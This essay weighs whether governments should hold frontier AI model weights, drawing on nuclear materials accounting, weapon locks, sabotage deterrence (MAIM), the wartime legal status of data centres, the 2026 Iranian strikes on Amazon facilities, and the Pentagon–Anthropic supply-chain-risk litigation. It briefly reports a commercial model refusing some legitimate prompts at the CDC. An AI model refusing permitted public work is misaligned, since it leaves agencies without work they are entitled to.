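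In 2004, Los Alamos couldn't find two classified disks. Partly because of security problems, the director shut down operations for up to ten months, at a cost of as much as $370 million. Someone had recorded bar codes for the disks, but investigators found that the disks had never existed, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005).

Plutonium is easier to keep track of, because an inspector can weigh it and do a simple sum:

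missing material = opening stock + received − shipped − closing stock

Suppose a site starts the month with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and ends with 99. It should have 105, so 6 kilograms are missing, about as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained, and somebody has to explain where they went.

This method can be inaccurate even for nuclear material. A plant that processes tonnes of material can have measurement errors larger than the amount needed for a bomb, and GAO reported that Los Alamos's accounts were unreliable when material moved within a building. But stealing plutonium at least reduces the amount left. If a thief copies a set of weights, the original is still there, so the same sum gives 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 and the accounts balance despite the theft.

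### Uranium, chips and weights

Chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium. Belfield borrows institutions from the nuclear world because advanced chips are physical, expensive and countable, and a frontier training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide. He notes that the sensitive nuclear goods under international export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies. His proposed treaty would give every chip an identity number, record its owners and send auditors to check a random sample.

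| | Fissile material | Bomb design | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does theft leave a gap in the inventory? | Yes, if it is big enough to measure | No | Yes | No |
| What does the thief still need? | A design and a workshop | Fissile material | A model to run | A few dozen chips |
| Can the owner get it all back? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| How long is it useful? | Far longer than a human life | Decades | Several years | Perhaps a year or two at the frontier |

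The rule that no applicant could have a bomb's worth of material would translate into a limit on chips per buyer. Take a limit of 10,000. A buyer who kept to it would struggle to train a rival model. But at 20 chips per copy of the trillion-weight model, the same buyer could run

10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 copies

of a stolen one. A limit like this slows down a rival who starts from nothing but does little against one who has the weights.

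Stealing a frontier model's weights therefore helps the thief much more than stealing the bomb's design did. With Fuchs's plans, the Soviet Union still needed years of mining and reactor building, while a thief with the weights needs only equipment that many companies already own.

The one advantage for the owner is that weights become obsolete faster than bomb designs. A bomb built from a four-year-old design could still destroy a city, but a four-year-old language model is far worse than models anyone can download for free. Groves's idea of using secrecy to gain time therefore suits weights fairly well. Keeping a model from a rival for 18 months would be a real success, even if the rival eventually got it.

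Belfield acknowledged in his September 2024 paper that the nuclear comparison depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model that matched one of OpenAI's, with a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model, and developers still spend billions to reach the frontier first. But if other developers can catch up cheaply, counting chips will miss some of them.

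### One buyer or millions

Some people expect states to take control of AI as they did of nuclear weapons, despite the differences between the two. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that governments have always taken charge of the military uses of technologies that change the balance of power between states, such as nuclear weapons, the internet, space launch, telephones and encryption. He grants that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours. He thinks this matters little, because the state needs authority over strategic uses rather than ownership of the underlying science, and a government that holds weights has a capability no supplier can withdraw.

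Encryption is an awkward example for him, since the US government asked for copies of the keys and gave up by about 2000. His other examples support looser government control than state custody. The government runs secret networks alongside the public internet and licenses rocket launches, but it doesn't own the internet or most of the rockets. This is closer to the nuclear system after 1964 than to the one Congress created in 1946.

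Hastings-Woodhouse also compares AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, and sees AI as a departure from the pattern because private companies are developing it with so little state involvement. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise the work, but warns that a central project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

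The strongest reason to reject the 1946 system as a model for AI is commercial. A bomb has one use and one lawful buyer. When the Commission took ownership of the country's fissile material, it had no paying customers, and it couldn't license a commercial use until it had reported to Congress and waited 90 days. Frontier models were on sale to the public long before governments took much interest in them. Grogan puts Anthropic's revenue at about $9 billion a year by the end of 2025. The Pentagon's contract with the company, signed that July, was worth at most $200 million, or about 2 percent of that revenue if paid in a single year.

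The source of funding also differs. Taxpayers paid for the Manhattan Project, so in 1946 the Commission mostly received property the government already owned. The project cost about $2 billion, very roughly $30 billion in today's money. Investors put that much into Anthropic in a single funding round in February 2026. If the government took ownership of the weights as it did of plutonium, it would probably owe a lot of compensation, and developers would have trouble raising money for the next model.

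Adam Thierer objects to public ownership of AI companies because officials would have to choose which technical approaches to pursue. This objection is also more serious for AI than it was for the bomb. The army knew what it wanted from a bomb, but nobody can specify everything that a general-purpose model should do for a hospital, a bank and a school.

The state could still hold an extra copy of the weights while the developer goes on selling access. But the nuclear system worked by keeping the material in as few hands as possible, and was never designed for that arrangement.

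### Inspecting a developer like a contractor

People most often suggest copying the nuclear system's laboratories. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the government for more than half a century. After the security failures, the Department of Energy put the contract out to bid, and in 2006 a consortium that included the university and the engineering firm Bechtel took over. Triad, the current operator, later replaced that consortium.

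The o3 arrangement at Los Alamos seems to reverse the roles of 1946, when the state owned the plutonium and private users held some of it. OpenAI, a private developer, presumably owns the o3 weights, and a government contractor holds a copy. Ownership gives OpenAI much less control than it gave the Commission, which could recall its plutonium and weigh what came back. If OpenAI recalled its drives, it could not tell whether a copy remained.

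Following the nuclear model more fully would mean that the government owned the data centre and the weights, while the developer trained and ran the models under contract. The government could then, in principle, replace a careless contractor and keep both, but much of a developer's value lies in what its employees know, and they could leave with the company. Even at Los Alamos, the university that lost its sole contract returned as part of the new consortium.

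Contractors also respond to what their contracts pay for. GAO found that the annual plans used to set the Los Alamos operator's fee did too little to reward lasting security improvements, and recommended tying more money to those improvements. A contract that paid an AI developer mainly for better models would recreate the pressure that leads private developers to neglect security.

The 1946 Act's contract conditions are easier to borrow than the laboratories themselves. Congress could require frequent inspections, regular reports, background checks and limits on subcontracting wherever a developer keeps frontier weights. The government would then have much of the supervision it has over a nuclear contractor without needing a copy of the weights.

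### A lock for weights

Around 1960, American inspectors visited air bases in Germany and Turkey and found aircraft loaded with working US nuclear bombs, with local pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked the sentry at the German base what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, tells the story in his history of nuclear locks.

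President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to lock them, according to the National Security Archive. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

A permissive action link is a lock that stops the people who guard and carry a nuclear weapon from using it until someone higher up sends a code. An early version took a four-digit code, and someone could try all 10,000 combinations one by one, so later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The most advanced locks also disabled it if anyone tried to bypass them, and the weapon then had to go back to the factory.

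Ordinary encryption does the same job better for weights in a vault. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a thief has no realistic chance of guessing it, even by attacking a million copies of the file at once. The key can be kept in another building, as the removable cores of early nuclear bombs were.

A model in daily use is much harder to lock than a nuclear weapon, because it has to stay unlocked all day, while the weapon needs its code only once. Confidential computing could in principle require new permission every morning, once it is strong enough to resist a leading state. Even then, the permission would cover everything the model can do, rather than a single act as with a weapon. An agency that unlocked the model to translate documents could also use it to search through citizens' messages.

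Deciding who should hold the code for nuclear weapons was fairly simple, because the president outranked the American officers and had never authorized the allies to fire on their own. A developer and its government have no agreed order of rank. If the developer issued the code, it could withdraw the government's copy almost as easily as it can close an account, but if the agency issued the code, the code would not limit the agency. Some early weapon locks allowed the combination to be split between two people. An agency and a court could split a model's key in the same way, although a judge would need far more technical help than courts now have to know what the agency was unlocking.

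The nuclear locks were slow to arrive even after the president ordered them. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller weapons still had none. The code at U.S. missile silos was reportedly 00000000. The military resisted locks for years, then accepted them because they let it spread weapons across more bases in a crisis without losing control of them. Good locks for model weights could have the same effect, since an agency that trusted them would have less reason to limit the number of copies.

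## Would state custody deter attacks or invite them?

Foreign states may be more or less willing to steal or destroy model weights held by the US government than weights held by a company. Supporters of state custody expect fear of retaliation to deter attackers. Opponents expect a government project to convince rivals that the model is a weapon, which would lead them to try to steal or destroy it early. Custody alone probably deters and provokes less than people expect. Spies are seldom punished for theft, whoever the victim is, and a missile attack on American soil would risk war whether it hit a government or a company building. A declared race to build a decisive weapon would provoke rivals much more than government storage of a copy of the weights.

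### Punishing thieves and bombers

A state thinking about an attack has to compare, roughly,

chance of success × value of the target

with

chance of punishment × cost of the punishment

If a government holds the weights, its guards might make theft less likely to succeed, and its power to retaliate might make the punishment more severe. A company can sue a thief, but a government can impose sanctions, hack the thief's networks or fire missiles.

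Suppose, for illustration, that a spy service has a 30 percent chance of stealing a model it values at 100, and a 5 percent chance of being punished for the theft, which it would count as a loss of 200. The expected gain is 0.30 × 100 = 30 and the expected punishment is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so it goes ahead. If state custody didn't make the theft less likely to succeed, it would have to more than triple the expected punishment to deter the service.

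State custody seems unlikely to deter attacks. Tracing a data theft often takes months, and proving who did it can expose the victim's own spies. Governments also spy on one another and mostly tolerate it. After the Office of Personnel Management breach, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

Theft from a company might even be easier to punish than theft from the government. The US government distinguishes between spying on other governments, which it does itself, and stealing companies' secrets for profit, which it condemns. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking firms such as U.S. Steel, and in 2015 the two countries' presidents agreed not to support hacking for commercial gain. American officials later accused China of breaking that agreement, so it offers little protection.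 Still, a foreign intelligence service that stole weights from the NSA would be doing what the NSA does, and Washington would have a weaker complaint than if the service had stolen them from OpenAI.

Bombing is different because an attacker can't easily deny launching a missile. But a strike on a private data centre in Virginia would be as much an attack on the United States as a strike on a federal building, so custody adds little here either. Sabotage by hackers falls in between. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, though Washington has never said exactly what would trigger a response. Private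 companies own most of that grid, so a government can evidently deter attacks on private property without taking it over.

The state can guard a site with more force than a company can. A company can hire armed guards, but American law doesn't let it shoot down a drone or jam its controls. That matters if the Gladstone study was right about how cheaply an attacker could disable a large data centre. Guards at the nuclear weapons laboratories may use deadly force to protect plutonium, and the military can put air defences around any site it chooses, including a private data centre.

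### Mutual sabotage

The best-known warning against a national project is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They use "superintelligence" in its older sense of AI far better than people at almost every mental task.

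The argument assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. If that state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too, so no promise of peaceful use could reassure them. The argument also assumes that rivals would see the danger coming, since they can spy on developers and a frontier data centre is too big to hide.

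Finally, the argument assumes that rival governments could act in time. They could start with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. If these assumptions hold, a government won't try to dominate the others because it expects them to wreck its project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other after being hit.

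On this view, a guarded desert compound, which some supporters of a state project imagine, would be a poor place for the weights. Satellites would find it, its purpose would be obvious, and a rival could attack before the work was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that anyone could defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a developer could not plausibly secure its weights against a superpower, and that trying would itself be an escalation. It favors security good enough to stop terrorists and criminals, while the great powers remain able to watch and sabotage one another. SL5, the security level people usually cite when arguing for state help, is meant to stop those powers.

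### Can rivals see enough, and would they strike?

MAIM works only if rivals can judge each other's progress correctly. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Chips and buildings are visible from outside, but new algorithms aren't. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or miss a real breakthrough. Arnold adds that a spy who can monitor a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too.

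It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that having a large fleet of AI systems design the next generation without human involvement is a big enough step. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks this process could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months to years. They also argue that vague threats can work, as such threats seem to have done in protecting the power grid.

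A rival that saw the danger might still not dare to attack. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. RAND's critique of MAIM, which Mazarr co-wrote, predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

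Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the paranoia comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. They think agreed warnings and inspections would calm the situation. They also say critics wrongly judge MAIM as a system of retaliation, when its purpose is to disable a project before it succeeds, which works even if nobody can tell who did it.

The reply about the race is fair, but their comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme is weaker now than when they made it in September 2025. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and began a war that was still going on in July. That war had other causes too, and Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to deter an attack, but it gives little support to the idea that sabotage can be kept limited.

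A government that made its weights almost impossible to steal might raise the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic missiles.

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI work, while dispersing, hiding and hardening their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient over trying to win a race. These writers disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about hardening, but neither group's advice leads to a single fortified national site. Such a site would look like a bid for dominance in Hendrycks and colleagues' view, and would put too much in one place in Mazarr's.

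### Does a state race defeat itself?

People who want the US government to race for superintelligence usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if these assumptions are correct, China has a strong reason to stop the American project, by force if necessary.

They argue that secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If spies can get into the project, China keeps pace by stealing research the United States paid for, but if they can't, China may attack. Very strict security also tends to concentrate the work in fewer places, so a single strike could do more damage. They cite an AI war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though players in a game don't face the real consequences of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk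 of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

One of their examples shows why a government might race anyway. Suppose it sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20 percent risk that China will build one if it holds back. If it cares only about its own survival, it should build. But add a 15 percent risk that building leads to a ruinous war, a figure chosen here for illustration:

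1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%

Now it is safer to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, a situation in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their payoff table, read in the way their argument requires, gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. For a country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth

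2p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1

so it should hold back whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspections could then be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

That result depends heavily on valuing a solo win at 2. If winning alone were worth 12, which is more than peace, racing would always be the better choice and trust wouldn't help. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for a low number, since the winner might lose control of the system, fight a war or see its own democracy collapse. But Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a higher number, and no evidence can yet settle which is right.

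The dilemma about spies also leaves out two possibilities. Good security might delay China by a year or two without shutting its spies out completely, and China might decide that even a dangerous American lead was less risky than attacking a nuclear power.

The trap is a serious objection to a declared race for military supremacy, but it doesn't show that every form of custody is self-defeating. A government may want a copy of a model to translate documents or find flaws in its own networks, and neither use requires a decisive advantage. Los Alamos openly holds the o3 weights, and no rival is known to have threatened the site over them.

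### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

In a war, the law allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a building or other object qualifies only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the Protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

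Whether a data centre is a lawful target depends on what it does, so a company's contract with an army doesn't make all the company's buildings targets. A data centre passes the first test if it runs AI for military operations or stores intelligence for them. Holding park rangers' personnel records doesn't qualify it, and neither does having trained a model that the army now runs elsewhere.

A data centre that serves both banks and an army can become a lawful target as a whole, but an attack on it must be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military gain. The gain is smaller if the army has backups elsewhere. The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian servers inside such a building as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is unsure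 whether a site is military must treat it as civilian.

State ownership doesn't settle whether a data centre is a lawful target. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that some objects, such as warplanes, are military by nature and can lawfully be attacked even when idle. Civilian infrastructure becomes a lawful target only through its use, location or intended use, and it becomes civilian again when the military use ends. The table applies these rules to four kinds of data centre. The entries for government sites are inferences, because the articles discuss commercial ones.

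| Data centre | Contribution to military action | Likely status in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, with no military work | None | Civilian |
| Commercial, running models for military operations | By use | Military objective while the use lasts, if an attack offers a definite advantage |
| Government-owned, testing models for a civilian agency | None from ownership alone | Civilian, unless the work supports the armed forces |
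| Government-owned, running models for the armed forces | By use, and perhaps by nature | Military objective in most cases |

State custody could matter most as evidence of intended use. An attacker needs reliable evidence that the enemy will put a site to military use, not just that it could. A general-purpose model at a company might never be used in a war. If a government took it over and announced that the model would bring military supremacy, the attacker would have much better evidence.

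The Pentagon's legal manual counts objects that help sustain an enemy's war effort as military targets, including oil exports that pay for it. Most states reject this view, but an enemy that adopted it might claim that any large American AI company was a fair target because of the money it earns.

These rules govern how states fight once a war has begun. They wouldn't make it lawful to bomb a rival's project in peacetime, since the UN Charter generally forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", but this is not settled law.

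### The data centres hit in 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) dates the strikes to March 2. The attacks caused fires and power cuts, and people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Further Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain later in March and in April, according to SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights group.

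In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon's sites in Bahrain and the Emirates were still offline in mid-September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had lost data permanently. Amazon was telling customers to leave and gave no date for recovery, and the Emirates was considering underground data centres (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

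In March, Iran gave military use as its main reason for the attacks. State television said the Revolutionary Guards wanted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This justification is odd because the law requires an attacker to establish a target's role before striking it. Tech Policy Press reports that state media also said the US military used AI hosted by Amazon, including Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. In July, the reported reason was retaliation. *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026), a thin account, says Iran was responding to American attacks on civilian infrastructure. The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

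Nobody has shown publicly that any military used the buildings Iran hit. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but it normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the March attacks likely war crimes. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests other motives, such as hurting America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences. Iran may also have targeted other American technology firms. The Intercept (2026) reported a list of "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" that included Microsoft and Google, though Microsoft denied that anything had hit its facilities.

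Both sides attacked data centres. SMEX cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

### How much the owner matters

The Gulf strikes show that private ownership doesn't protect a data centre once an enemy associates its owner with the armed forces. State ownership didn't prevent attacks either. In the same campaign, Iran fired at American military bases, which have armed guards and air defences and belong to a government that was certain to retaliate. Because the war was already under way, these strikes are weak evidence of whether a threat of retaliation would prevent an attack in peacetime. They do suggest that transferring a data centre to the state would make little difference in a war.

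The US military already uses frontier models from private companies, including on classified networks. A rival that wants to weaken American forces therefore already has reason to attack those companies, even without state custody. Custody could, however, change where the military work happens. If the armed forces ran their models only in their own buildings, an enemy would have a weaker legal excuse for bombing a commercial data centre that banks and hospitals rely on. How much that protects civilians depends on whether the enemy cares about the law, and Iran struck data centres without showing that they had any military use.

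Moving the military's copy elsewhere also means having more copies. An extra copy gives thieves another target, but it makes losing every copy much less likely. Suppose each of two sites has an independent 10 percent yearly risk that an attack destroys it. The chance of losing both copies in a year is then

0.10² = 1%

compared with 10 percent for a single site.

Storing copies of the weights in several places makes them harder to destroy but easier to steal, so a government should spread them out only if it worries more about bombs than spies. A single national project would reduce the risk of theft, but it would give an enemy the most to gain from one successful strike.

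## Is dependence on a private developer a security risk for the state?

A company that supplies a government with an AI model may withdraw it, weaken it or forbid a particular use. The Pentagon and Anthropic spent most of 2026 in court over whether this makes Anthropic a security risk. The record of their dispute suggests that the risk is real but lies mainly in future versions. A developer can't access a model it has already delivered to a classified network, but it decides how the next one will behave. Holding a copy of the weights therefore protects a government well against a sudden cutoff but does little to reduce its long-term dependence on the developer.

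### What the military wants to be sure of

If an air force planned its flights with a model, officers would learn what the model does well, engineers would build other software around it, and the people who used to do the work by hand would move to other jobs. If the supplier then cut off access during a war, the air force couldn't return to its old methods overnight. A weakened model might do more harm than losing the model entirely, since the planners could go on trusting it for weeks.

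Armed forces have always bought weapons from private companies. They can use a tank without its maker's permission, but a supplier can withhold a service that runs on its own equipment. Elon Musk has said that in September 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had plenty of Starlink terminals but couldn't use them there without the company's cooperation.

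National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 5, 2026, which offers developers help against spies, is also the American government's main response to this problem. In it, the White House accused earlier administrations of creating "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Section 2(c), on assurance, directs agencies to make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on. Such parties must also be unable to disable or degrade the system, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

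Section 2(c) of the memorandum is demanding because it concerns what a supplier could do rather than what it intends. A company that has never refused anything still fails if it could close the account. Agencies may use "contractual clauses or other means", but a clause can only forbid a company to cut off service, and the company could still do it. Read strictly, the rule prevents agencies from querying a model on the developer's own servers for anything important. It favours copies on machines that the government or its contractors run, though the memorandum never mentions weights.

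Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. They can end a contract "for default", which treats the company as having broken it and can make the company liable for the cost of a replacement. They can also end it "for convenience", which doesn't require the company to be at fault but normally means the government pays for work already done. The rule also covers subcontractors. It doesn't define a pattern, so a company can't tell whether refusing one clause in several negotiations would count. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four headings to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

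An agency head can waive the termination rule for up to a year if national security requires using the supplier, but must report the waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that most people saw the rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic. Breaking Defense pointed out that the waiver could let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos. If the best model for a job comes from a company that sets conditions, the government may have to keep buying it, whatever its policy on dependence.

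### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of the agreed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks a target on its own.

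In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. CEO Dario Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to cover, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

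Things got worse after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal, cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department, before it took any action, that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

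On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier because it could sabotage or manipulate their systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

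The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also expected Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, because the military couldn't replace Claude immediately.

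Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here", but they never reached a deal. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because each law sends challenges to a different court. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations while she considered the case.

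The D.C. Circuit appeals court declined on April 8 to suspend the other. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, MeriTalk reported. Contractors therefore still couldn't use Claude on defence contracts.

### Two laws, two rulings

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which explains much of the difference between the rulings.

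| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Systems covered | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
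| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Outcome | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Nobody produced evidence of a way to do this. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Updating Claude there requires replacing it with a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government stopped defending the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

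That left only trust as a reason for singling out Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had lost trust in the company because it criticised them publicly, which made the measures unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. Michael had complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that the government should have given the company notice and a hearing first, and that the designation didn't meet the terms of the 2010 law.

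Lin also thought the government's behaviour didn't fit its stated fear. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. By April, officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier whenever it liked.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, saw "ample support" for the department's decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

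The refused tasks presumably include some at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. According to Lin's order, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. This is weak evidence about the military version, but it shows that training can interfere with a legitimate public task without anyone at the company intending it.

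Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

Both courts can be right on the technical facts, because Lin considered the model the department already had and Katsas was concerned with the ones it would need later. But every developer trains and replaces its models, so the majority's point about new versions also applies to OpenAI or Google. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument, and that is also true of the technology of Anthropic's rivals.

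Anthropic stood apart because it refused to sign a clause allowing all lawful uses. A company that has signed presumably has less reason to train its models to refuse such uses, so Anthropic's refusal is some evidence of risk. But government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgements into a model whatever its contract said. If so, the clause the department demanded would not have removed the danger.

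The courts disagree more directly about free speech. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it didn't cause the exclusion. Katsas's reasoning, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, relies on timing. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract in 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the talks failed. Hegseth set his deadline two days before Amodei's public refusal, and the threat depended on the contract term.

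This explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the Department of Veterans Affairs had to suspend it or why a defence contractor couldn't use it for unrelated commercial work. Lin also judged those wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition.

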